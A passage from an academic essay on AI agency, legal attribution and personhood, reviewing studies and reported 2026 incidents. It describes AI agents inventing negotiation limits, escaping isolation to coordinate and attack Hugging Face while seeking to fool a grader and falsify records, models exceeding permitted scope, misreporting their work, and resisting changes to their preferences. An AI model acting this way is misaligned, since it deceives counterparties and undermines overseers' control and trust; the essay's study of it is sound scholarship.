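Gervais and Nay have the most developed recent version of this approach. They separate three issues:

- *Status* is about whether something is a legal person, with rights and duties of its own.
- *Attribution* is about whose intention and responsibility the law should recognise when the system acts.
- *Governance* is about the practical arrangements, such as liability rules, regulation and insurance.

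They think the law can settle attribution without changing a program's status. Courts have never needed direct access to a person's mind to decide what the person intended. In the Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm. The court enforced the contract because his words and behaviour had reasonably led the buyer to take him seriously.

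To decide when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

1. *Autonomy and initiative:* how far the system went beyond what a human told it to do.
2. *Goal persistence:* whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles.
3. *Inducement of reliance:* whether its designers made it to win people's trust or emotional involvement.
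4. *Opacity:* whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
5. *Deployment context:* whether it operates in a risky setting or deals with vulnerable people.

They support the first two factors with experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a web server while the researchers' software introduced faults, such as missing components and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In another experiment, pairs of AI agents negotiated software licences 100 times. They always reached agreement, but they consistently misrepresented their positions without being told to, for example by inventing limits on their budgets.

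These results are preliminary. An AI system, Claude Code, designed and ran much of the work and did the first evaluation, with little human direction. Keeping to an assigned goal is weak evidence of intention, since simpler programs do that too. The invented budgets are more informative for lawyers because they show how someone might suffer a loss that no human planned.

Suppose a company's AI agent tells a seller that it can't pay more than $80,000 when its real limit is $100,000, and the seller accepts $80,000. Suppose also that a court would treat this as fraud if an employee had done it deliberately. Fraud usually requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If the AI agent is only a tool and nobody at the company knew what it had said, the statement may not be fraudulent. Gervais and Nay's approach would let the court treat the statement as deliberate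 and hold the company responsible.

The factors are less helpful as a test of intention. Opacity and deployment context may be good reasons to make a company pay, but they don't make its program's conduct any more intentional. A system could harm a vulnerable person entirely by accident, in a way that nobody can explain. This may not trouble Gervais and Nay, who accept that "intent" is a legal tool for allocating responsibility. But their list combines evidence that a system acted purposefully with reasons for holding somebody liable, and a court would have to separate the two.

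### A role or a channel

DeMott and McCullagh treat agency as a role that someone takes on, with duties attached. Gervais and Nay, like the legislators who wrote about electronic agents, focus mainly on how one party's acts can count as another's. Human agents usually fit both descriptions. Ben owes Nora loyalty, and his bookings can bind her. A program's acts can count as another party's under existing law, but the program can't take on the role of an agent with duties.

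The third party mostly needs the program's acts to be treated as its user's. An airline that sells a ticket to Nora's program wants to know that she will pay, and it doesn't need the program to owe her anything. But if the program favours an airline that pays its developer a commission, treating the program's acts as Nora's gives her no claim against anyone. To have a claim, she needs a person who owes her loyalty, such as a company that has agreed to act as her agent.

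That company might not be the only one that influences what the program does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for parties that stand behind an AI agent without being its acknowledged principal. Lee would adapt agency law to deal with them rather than abandon it. On the role view, the adapted law would have to settle both whose act the booking was and who owed Nora loyalty.

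Accidents are harder for the channel view. If Ben carelessly hits a cyclist while driving on an errand for Nora, his employer, Nora generally has to pay, even if she did nothing wrong. Gervais and Nay would extend this rule to AI agents and define the scope of a system's "employment" by the task it is given. But an employer is liable in these cases only if the employee wronged someone. If a delivery robot hits the cyclist, the program steering it hasn't broken a duty of care, because it had no such duty.

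A court could instead ask whether a careful human driver would have stopped and, if so, make the robot's user pay. This follows Ayres and Balkin's suggestion and seems workable. But it makes the user liable for conduct that was nobody's fault, and calling the program her agent isn't enough to justify that. Another reason is needed, perhaps that she benefits from the robot and can buy insurance more easily than the cyclist can.

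A program's acts can bind someone without the program being a person, but only a person can owe the principal loyalty. Whether to call the program an "agent" when it provides only the channel is partly a matter of terminology, but DeMott is right that the choice of word can mislead a court about which other rules apply.

### Systems with no traceable principal

Attribution also needs someone to attribute the act to. In their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), Seán Boddy and co-authors argue that an AI agent may have a hidden principal or none at all. They classify AI agents like dogs and their wild relatives, by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to an owner. A Pomeranian is fairly harmless and has an owner you can sue if it bites you, while a wolf has no owner.

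In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who helped develop this comparison, describes two ways such systems could arise. AI agents might create others through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect the last one to a human being. Or someone might start an AI agent and forget about it, leaving it to run like a stray dog after its task has ended.

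Current examples are less clear. Weinstock describes as ownerless an AI agent that spread false claims about a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. But according to Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), the human responsible later contacted the volunteer anonymously, so there was someone behind the system. Boddy and colleagues also mention the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, notes that OpenAI would be a clear target for a lawsuit because its own AI agents carried out the attack.

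Even a stray system was started by someone. That person may no longer be its principal, since it isn't doing anything she now wants, but she could still be liable for leaving it running. Layered systems are more troubling because finding the person behind one could cost more than the harm it caused. A wolf in the strict sense, a system with no human anywhere in its history, remains hypothetical.

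Boddy and colleagues propose a "digital collar" for AI agents whose principals are hidden. The collar would identify the responsible party and what the agent can do, and websites could refuse entry to systems without one. For AI agents with no identifiable principal, they propose a form of incorporation that would require an agent to have assets or insurance before it could use the open network, so that anyone it harmed could claim compensation.

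This partly answers the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection to a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, to let AI agents own and manage their own corporations. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports that Harari asked what we could do to something that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Requiring assets or insurance would provide compensation, but it wouldn't deter a system that doesn't care about losing money.

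Boddy and colleagues expect that some wild AI agents might choose to incorporate to get access to the network. An agent that needs the network to pursue its goal would have a reason to accept the conditions, even if it didn't want money for its own sake. But if it could evade the restrictions, it would have a reason to do that instead, so the proposal depends on how well websites enforce them.

Incorporating an AI agent would make it a legal person without giving it a principal. But if it had the capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, it would fall within the Restatement's fourth category of persons. It could then become Nora's travel agent, and if it overspent by $120, she could claim the money from it.

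## What the behaviour of AI systems shows about their purposes

A legislature could make an AI agent a legal person by statute, but it couldn't give the agent a purpose that way. Whether AI systems have purposes depends partly on what they do, and researchers now have evidence from several experiments and one very large incident. The evidence concerns whether these systems keep to a goal when they meet obstacles, whether their preferences are stable, whether their written reasons drive their behaviour, and whether they pursue ends that nobody set for them.

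### Effort on a block-building task

A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

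$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can. Random choices would produce a 15 cm tower on average, and the model is capable of building one of 17 cm. If it builds a 16 cm tower, halfway between the two, it scores 0.5. A less capable model that built a 16 cm tower would score 1 if that was the tallest it could build. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, does not adjust for ability in this way.

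Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing it on each part of a task separately. The tasks involved three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but measurements were typically off by about 10%. In one task, it had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In another, it was given the heights and had to build two towers as close in height as possible. During this task, a fifth of its actions went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia repeatedly interrupted it. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times with each number of blocks.

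Most of the models did less than they could. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the larger task's length didn't explain the difference. Interruptions did less damage than one might expect. No model completed the task with interruptions perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did nearly as well as their separate abilities predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly general trait of a model.

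A transcript from Gemini 1.5 Pro illustrates the shortfall. The model measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each. It added, "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor pair of towers. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, so they must have been too high.

If an agent is whatever we can best explain by its goals, there are two explanations of this behaviour. The model may be only weakly directed at building good towers, or it may also have a second goal that competes with the first. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, much as people and animals balance their goals against saving energy. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but stayed well below what it could have achieved. We would expect this if training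 had given the model a preference for short answers that a few words in the prompt couldn't remove, but it would also fit a weak goal.

On the reasons account, Gemini 1.5 Pro looks like a case of weakness of will, in which someone judges that she ought to do one thing and does another. But weakness of will requires a real judgement, and the model may only have produced the sentence that a sensible person would write at that point. For those who think an agent must have a purpose of its own, the test could hardly matter, because the experimenters supplied the goal, and even a model that scored 1 would only be an instrument that pursued that goal more fully.

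The models tested were from early 2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often invented the results of their own actions, which made them hard to score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that as systems improve, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of their objectives, because a system may be helpful as a means to some other objective.

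### Task length

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A model with a "time horizon" of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

A longer horizon doesn't necessarily show a stronger attachment to goals. Boddy and Joseph (2025) object in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that METR's tests, like most tests of AI agents, don't separate agency from intelligence. A model may fail a long task because it lacks the skill, loses track of the goal or stops too soon, and we can't tell which from its horizon. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model worked for two hours, since it may finish in minutes.

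The measurements are still some evidence of persistence, because a model that completes a long task can keep to a goal for at least as many steps as the task required. They don't show that the model would keep going when success was unlikely, or that it has any goal before the evaluator assigns one.

### Choosing between parrots and property rights

A purpose should stay the same when a question is reworded. If a guest chooses tea when we offer "tea or coffee" and coffee when we offer "coffee or tea", we haven't learned which she prefers.

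Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented these in pairs and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then tried to summarise all of a model's choices by giving each outcome an average utility *m* and a variance *v*, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

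$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the parrot's average utility is 1 higher than that of property rights, and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

The rankings predicted choices increasingly well as the models got larger. They could easily have failed, because there are almost 125,000 possible pairs of outcomes, and a model that chose arbitrarily in each pair would not fit any single ranking. The largest models also had few circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

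Changes in wording are a harder test of a model's preferences, because the order of the options can affect the answer. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked in both orders and pooled the results. If a model always answers "A", pooling gives each outcome 50%, and the model appears indifferent. If a model chooses the parrot 95% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, pooling gives 75%, which looks like a moderate preference even though the order strongly affects the answer. The rankings thus describe what remains after order effects have cancelled out, but a user who asks only once gets an answer that is still subject to them.

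This doesn't make the rankings meaningless, since people's choices also vary with framing, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent across versions of the same question. But swapping the options changes the wording only slightly, and a bigger change could produce a different answer. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

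Davidson's theory allows for this, because people can be wrong about their own attitudes. Someone who explains behaviour by goals would ask which of the two answers predicts more of what the model does, and a list of forced choices provides little evidence of that. Giving GPT-4o a budget for disaster relief and seeing how it spent the money would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues took a small step in this direction by asking open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

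Defenders of the own-purpose view can reply that a language model cannot keep a parrot, so its answer expresses a preference about a situation that couldn't make anything better or worse for it. The answer may also belong to a character that the model plays in response to the question. Defenders could also cite the finding that larger models rank outcomes similarly. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. This similarity is weaker evidence, since people who grow up in the same town also share tastes that are still their own.

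One result does bear on whether models care about anything. Mazeika and colleagues presented models with descriptions of futures in which their present preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more averse than smaller ones to losing the preferences they held most firmly. Someone who values her friends would likewise refuse a pill that made her stop valuing them. But the models were again only choosing between descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

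### Stated reasons and actual behaviour

A model's stated reason, like a written plan, may have no effect on what the model does. Suppose Nora's travel program writes, "The conference is cancelled, so I should check before buying the ticket," and then checks. To test whether that sentence affected its behaviour, we could delete the sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still checks.

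Everitt and colleagues did something similar with reasons given by the user. When they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a reason not to try, telling it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", its performance fell. By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro's own remark that it should measure the blocks again did not change what it did next.

The incident at Hugging Face produced a much larger record of written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises. In each one, the AI agent had to obtain a secret code by exploiting a particular weakness in a practice program. The designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI meant the AI agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face's systems.

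*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the AI agents' reasoning.

The AI agents had worked out how to get the secret codes without solving the exercises. They didn't just submit the codes, because they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a code improperly. So they looked for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked. But OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the codes they already had.

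The mistake is informative because the goal of getting a high score explains the attack only when combined with the AI agents' false belief about the grader. If they had been right about the grader, the same goal would have led them to submit their codes and stop. Similarly, the officer's sinking of the *Bismarck* makes sense only if we know that he took it for the *Tirpitz*. The AI agents repeatedly wrote down their false belief and acted as if they held it.

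The systems probably weren't writing for an audience either. Many were keen to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering the reasoning in which they discussed doing so. One thought its reasoning might not be recorded.

Their remarks about what was allowed had much less effect. Wijk and colleagues found that AI agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but very rarely held back. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A third asked the group for permission to email a stranger and request access to some data, then dropped the plan when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. This last case is close to the experiment with Nora's program, because a new reason came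 from outside and the behaviour changed. However, it is a single case, and the agent may have responded to the veto rather than the reason behind it.

In most cases, the AI agents stated a reason to stop but didn't act on it. Predictions of what a system will do should therefore allow for the possibility that some of the reasons it writes down affect its behaviour more than others.

A model's later account to its user of what it did may be even less reliable. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that OpenAI described it as more deceptive than its predecessor. A careless summary can be just as false, but a false report is deceptive in the full sense only if it is meant to make someone believe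 something untrue. Calling the model deceptive in that sense therefore assumes it has a purpose.

### A misread instruction, a habit or a purpose

OpenAI asked the AI agents to obtain codes by a particular route. They abandoned that route but kept the goal of obtaining the codes. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Most had several motives. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand the grader.

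They acknowledge that they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the AI agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The transcripts are evidence against the explanation that the AI agents misunderstood their instructions. If the agents had thought that breaking into Hugging Face was part of the exercise, they would have been pursuing OpenAI's purpose as they understood it, however badly. But in the sample that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

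Misunderstanding more plausibly explains why the AI agents obeyed one another. They readily accepted assignments from strangers on the message board, and some treated the board as an authority that could approve or forbid an action. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate with other AI agents in some situations. They may have taken another agent's message as an instruction, though nothing OpenAI had told them gave that agent authority over them.

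Another possibility is that training, which rewards models for passing tests, left them with a habit of looking for a pass by any available means. We can tell a habit from a purpose by checking whether the behaviour continues once it stops being useful. The mouse with a habit of turning right keeps turning right after the cheese has moved. Everitt and colleagues saw something like this when weaker models got stuck measuring the same block over and over.

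The AI agents at Hugging Face were more flexible. One of the main organisers on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected with the exercises. It sent others to look, they found nothing, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack. It evidently treated the attack as a means to an end. The AI agents were much less flexible about pursuing a passing score, and many kept trying for one after concluding that their exercise was impossible. That persistence may well come from training, but, as with the sheepdog, this wouldn't show that the AI agents didn't have passing as a purpose.

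The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to ask whether they can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs, and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause. Answers would help OpenAI prevent a repetition, and would also show how general the tendency is. If training had rewarded AI agents for tricking one particular grader, and they tricked only graders like it, "habit" would describe the tendency better than "purpose".

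The best candidate for a goal that nobody had set is the help that AI agents gave one another. They often shared discoveries that could not improve their own scores. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own attempts, or ended them, to gather information for the others. This is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to pass its own exercise, and easier to explain if they wanted exercises like theirs to be passed, no matter by whom. But pressure also played a part, because some agents had the job of recruiting volunteers and pressed them to keep their promises. Several volunteers also believed that their own attempts were already worthless, so they weren't giving up much.

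On the reasons account, this conduct is the most favourable evidence so far. The AI agents had ends, held beliefs about how to achieve them, compared the costs, and changed their plans when they learned something. It is hard to explain behaviour by goals and describe the attack in any other way. The enactive view is less favourable. A bacterium regulates its behaviour according to what keeps it alive, whereas some of these AI agents ended their own runs for the sake of a test result. The hunger striker shows that an agent can act against its own survival, but her action comes out of a life and a history. An AI agent that began work a day or two earlier has much less of either, and passing the test wouldn't have kept it running.

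### Finishing a task and staying within its limits

The block-building models stopped too soon, and the AI agents at Hugging Face carried on too long. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that these faults may be connected. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking the user's permission, and relied on external tools when that was unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that it had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

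It isn't obvious why persistence should conflict with obedience. Ben would be persistent if he rang ten airlines to find Nora a flight for $500, and disobedient if he gave up and paid $620. A good assistant can be persistent without being disobedient because he treats the limit as part of what Nora wants. A system that treats a limit as another obstacle to finishing the task will break more limits as it gets better at overcoming obstacles. On this explanation, such a system has its user's goal but only part of her purpose. OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause, so this explanation is a guess about GPT-6.1 Astra.

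The UK government's AI Security Institute had earlier tested GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 was to succeed, in simulations that harmed nobody outside them. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, but it faced a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out the attack even when its instructions prohibited anything not listed.

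In its written reasons for doing so, the model sometimes noted that an action was outside the permitted scope but continued because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This is a misreading, since the instructions could forbid everything that wasn't on the list. At other times it continued because it thought the action was harmless, which means it had understood the limit but decided that it didn't matter in this case. The model may have suspected that it was in a simulation, in which case it was right that the action was harmless. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also switched off. The institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, and someone who lets such a model into her accounts would want it to obey a limit whether or not it thinks the situation is real.

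### Rigidity, independence and persistence

Boddy and Joseph treat agency as separate from intelligence and propose describing the agency of such systems along three dimensions that often appear in the literature. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it can proceed on reasonable assumptions without asking a human. *Goal persistence* is how steadily it pursues a goal through obstacles, changing its strategy when necessary. They offer these as a starting point that still needs testing, but the dimensions fit the evidence well.

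| Systems | Preference rigidity | Independent operation | Goal persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-building models (Everitt and colleagues) | Not tested directly, though effort was fairly consistent across tasks | Not tested | Incomplete in most models |
| Models choosing between outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | Higher in larger models, but only in answers to questions | Not tested | Not tested |
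| AI agents in the Hugging Face incident | Unclear: they kept seeking a pass but readily changed projects | Very high | Very high, in some cases for days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra in OpenAI's tests | Not reported | High enough to exceed its permission | Better than before on difficult tasks |

The evidence of independence is especially clear at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found three to six cases in which an AI agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none of the agents did so.

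The evidence is weakest for preference rigidity, which matters most to whether a system has purposes of its own. An AI agent could be persistent and independent, working for days without help and getting round every obstacle, yet have no aim that outlasted the task. To find a lasting aim, researchers would have to follow the same system through many unrelated tasks and see whether it kept pursuing the same outcome, even when this conflicted with its instructions. Mazeika and colleagues' rankings suggest what to look for, but they don't show whether a model would act on them.

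Boddy and Joseph also suggest an experiment, though their aim is regulation. They would train simple programs to measure each dimension from a model's internal activity, then use "agency sliders" to turn that dimension up or down by adjusting the activity. If the sliders worked, OpenAI could raise a model's persistence while leaving everything else alone and see whether the model exceeded its permission more often. If it did, overstepping would be a by-product of persistence, and there would be less reason to look for a separate purpose behind it.

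## Whether agency requires personhood or personhood requires agency

Suppose researchers followed one AI system through hundreds of unrelated tasks and found that it kept working towards the same aim, whatever its users wanted. They would have good evidence that it had a purpose of its own, but most people would still hesitate to call it a person. Some philosophers think we should also hesitate to call it an agent, because they think only a person really acts. Others think that something has to be an agent before it can be a person.

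Both claims are about moral personhood. Legal personhood is different, since a legislature can give it to almost anything. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reasons for granting legal personhood. Instrumental reasons concern accountability and administrative efficiency, as when the law lets a customer sue a company instead of its thousand shareholders. Inherent reasons appeal to moral worth and autonomy, so only they connect legal personhood to moral personhood. Chesterman thinks neither kind yet justifies making AI systems legal persons.

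### What makes someone a person

John Locke defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. In the same chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he called "person" a forensic, or legal, term, which we use to say who did something and who deserves praise or punishment for it. Locke thought that if a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, passed into a cobbler's body, the resulting man would be answerable for the prince's past actions and not the cobbler's. He added that "person" applies only to intelligent agents who can follow a law and be happy or miserable.

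Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), described two drug addicts who each want to take the drug and also want not to. One of them wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him, even if it usually isn't. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition and thought it essential to being a person. The other addict doesn't care which desire moves him. Frankfurt called him a "wanton" and denied that he was a person. But the wanton still looks for a dealer and takes the drug, and Frankfurt allowed that such a being might reason very well about how to get what it wants.

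Daniel Dennett's essay *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) gives six conditions for being a person. A person is rational, has states such as beliefs and desires, and is treated by others as having them. A person can also treat others this way, use language, and be self-conscious in the special sense that it can examine and change its own desires. The first three conditions describe what Dennett called an intentional system, and many animals meet them. The later conditions depend on the earlier ones, because nobody can treat another being as having beliefs without having beliefs of their own.

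These accounts disagree about what a person needs besides agency, but all three start from a being that acts. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, makes this explicit by listing three necessary conditions, of which agency is the first:

1. *Agency.* It is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals, or, as Ward thinks amounts to the same thing, it adapts robustly in many environments to achieve coherent goals.
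2. *Theory of mind.* It has beliefs about what others believe, and can use them to communicate.
3. *Self-awareness.* It knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by introspection, and can evaluate its own goals and change them.

Ward says that whether a system has beliefs about beliefs depends partly on whether it has beliefs at all, which the first condition, agency, covers. The second condition therefore builds on the first, and so does the last part of the third, since a system can't reconsider its goals if it has none.

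Ward found the evidence about the language models of the time inconclusive. They did better than people on some tests of theory of mind, but small changes in the prompt affected their results. They also had some knowledge of themselves, but knowing that a fact applies to oneself is harder than knowing the fact. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a shopper notices that someone is leaving a trail of sugar on the floor, and only later realises that he is the one leaving it. Similarly, an AI system might know that systems of a certain type should send their users regular updates, yet send none because it doesn't know that it is of that type. Ward knew of no tests of whether a system can reflect on its goals and change them, the capacity that Frankfurt and Dennett thought most distinctive of persons.

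Ward asks which entity would be the person if a model met the conditions, since many exact copies can run at once. If a thousand copies have a record of making the same promise, Locke's theory seems to imply that each of them made it. His test works for human beings partly because one person's memories aren't copied into other people.

### The circularity argument

If being a person depends on being an agent, it seems that being an agent can't depend on being a person. The argument has three steps:

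1. To be a person, something must already be an agent in the capacity sense.
2. Suppose that to be an agent, something must already be a person.
3. Then nothing could become either, because it would have to be the other first.

The argument depends on the word "already". Without it, the first two steps would mean only that all persons are agents and all agents are persons. Both could be true, just as a triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles. The argument therefore rules out using personhood to explain agency while also using agency to explain personhood, but it doesn't show that there are agents who aren't persons.

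### Korsgaard's reply

Christine Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) gives the strongest reply, that neither agency nor personhood comes first. She begins with the difference between what a person does and what merely happens in them. A movement is mine only if it comes from me as a whole and not from some force within me. But people have conflicting impulses, so we need to explain what makes someone a whole.

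Suppose Ann has promised to help a friend move house but wakes up wanting to stay in bed. On Korsgaard's view, if the stronger impulse simply wins, it has moved her and she hasn't acted. If she asks which impulse gives her a reason, and decides according to a principle she is prepared to live by, then getting up is her own act. By deciding this way, she also makes herself someone who keeps promises, so she is not a complete person before she acts.

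Korsgaard argued that a person can create herself, though it may seem that she would have to exist already to do it, because every living thing does something similar. A giraffe keeps itself in existence as a giraffe by eating and digesting leaves, and we don't ask whether the giraffe or the activity came first. If this is right, acting and becoming a person are one achievement, just as buying and selling are one transaction, and the first step of the circularity argument is mistaken about persons.

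Animals are a problem for this reply if it is meant to cover all action. A dog digging for its bone has never considered whether wanting a bone is a reason to dig. If all acting were making oneself a person, the dog would either be a person or not be acting, and neither is plausible.

Korsgaard avoided this choice. She held that animals act, and that their instincts do for them what principles do for us. A dog's instincts determine how it responds to what it perceives and make its movements those of one animal pursuing its own life. But a dog can't step back from its instincts and choose other principles. So on her account, all agents constitute themselves, but only some do so as *persons*. This is a good account of how adult humans differ from dogs, but it implies that agency doesn't require personhood.

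Small children are another example. An eighteen-month-old girl who throws her spoon on the floor, watches someone pick it up and throws it again is acting, though she has no principles to live by. A defender of the stricter view could say that she isn't yet acting in the full sense, but that would make full action a special kind of action, as acting for reasons was in our comparison of people with spiders.

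An AI system could therefore act without being a person. Some already look somewhat like Frankfurt's wanton. Many of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were resourceful in pursuing a passing score and sometimes doubted that the attack was ethical, but their doubts rarely affected what they did. Korsgaard's demand for unity may be harder for AI systems to meet than a demand for personhood would suggest. Ward notes that irrelevant features of a prompt sometimes change how language models behave, and a movement is difficult to attribute to a system as a whole if a trivial change in wording would have reversed it. This is a reason to doubt their agency that does not depend on whether they are persons.

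### Persons that never act

The law provides examples in the other direction. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two human guardians act in its name. *Deities’ Rights* (Das Acevedo, 2023) explains that Hindu temple deities in India can take part in lawsuits, incur debts and own property. In 2018, a lawyer suggested to India's Supreme Court that a deity could also have constitutional rights.

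*Personification in Private Law* (Oza, 2026) argues that the law can personify rivers and idols because of how it assigns the exercise of legal powers. A river can hold the power to sue while its guardians decide whether to use it. Oza adds that this arrangement creates a new place where decisions are made. When the guardians settle a lawsuit, they are not disposing of their own rights or the government's.

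The river acts through its guardians only in the sense in which Nora buys a ticket when Ben books it for her. But Nora could have booked it herself, whereas human beings perform every legal act attributed to the river. The river itself flows and floods, but these are not legal acts. So a legal person need not be an agent in the capacity sense, and the claim that personhood presupposes agency holds only for moral persons.

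Shruti Rajagopalan sets these examples in a longer history, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples run from the Roman *universitas* (a body such as a town or an association) to the corporation, the Hindu idol, the river and the *waqf*, an Islamic endowment. Unlike an idol, which has legal status but does nothing by itself, an AI agent does a great deal without legal status, and sometimes nobody can identify a human who is responsible for it.

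Rajagopalan concludes that making AI agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. She tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability in three situations: one firm builds and runs the AI agent, separate known firms build and run it, or nobody can identify who built it or who runs it. All five fail in the last situation because there is nobody to bear responsibility. Personhood alone would give a victim a defendant to name in a lawsuit, but that defendant would be only "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

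She proposes instead to borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. Operators would register and identify an AI agent, have it verified, prove that they could pay for damage, and keep it traceable throughout its existence. The authorities could suspend it. Boddy and colleagues' proposal to incorporate ownerless AI agents would partly meet her objection, because it requires assets or insurance. But the incorporated agents would still lack human officeholders, who on her account have long made nonhuman persons manageable.

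### Companies and group judgments

Like the river, a company acts through human beings. But a company can have a policy that none of its directors likes, while a river has no views for its guardians to carry out. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right.

Laukyte (2017) sets out a simple account of agency in *Artificial agents among us*. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how things should be, and the capacity to process both and act on them. It must also meet standards of rationality, so that its states fit its environment, one another and its actions. A thermostat set to 25°C that registered 15°C and cooled the room to 10°C would not make sense as an agent, unless it was broken.

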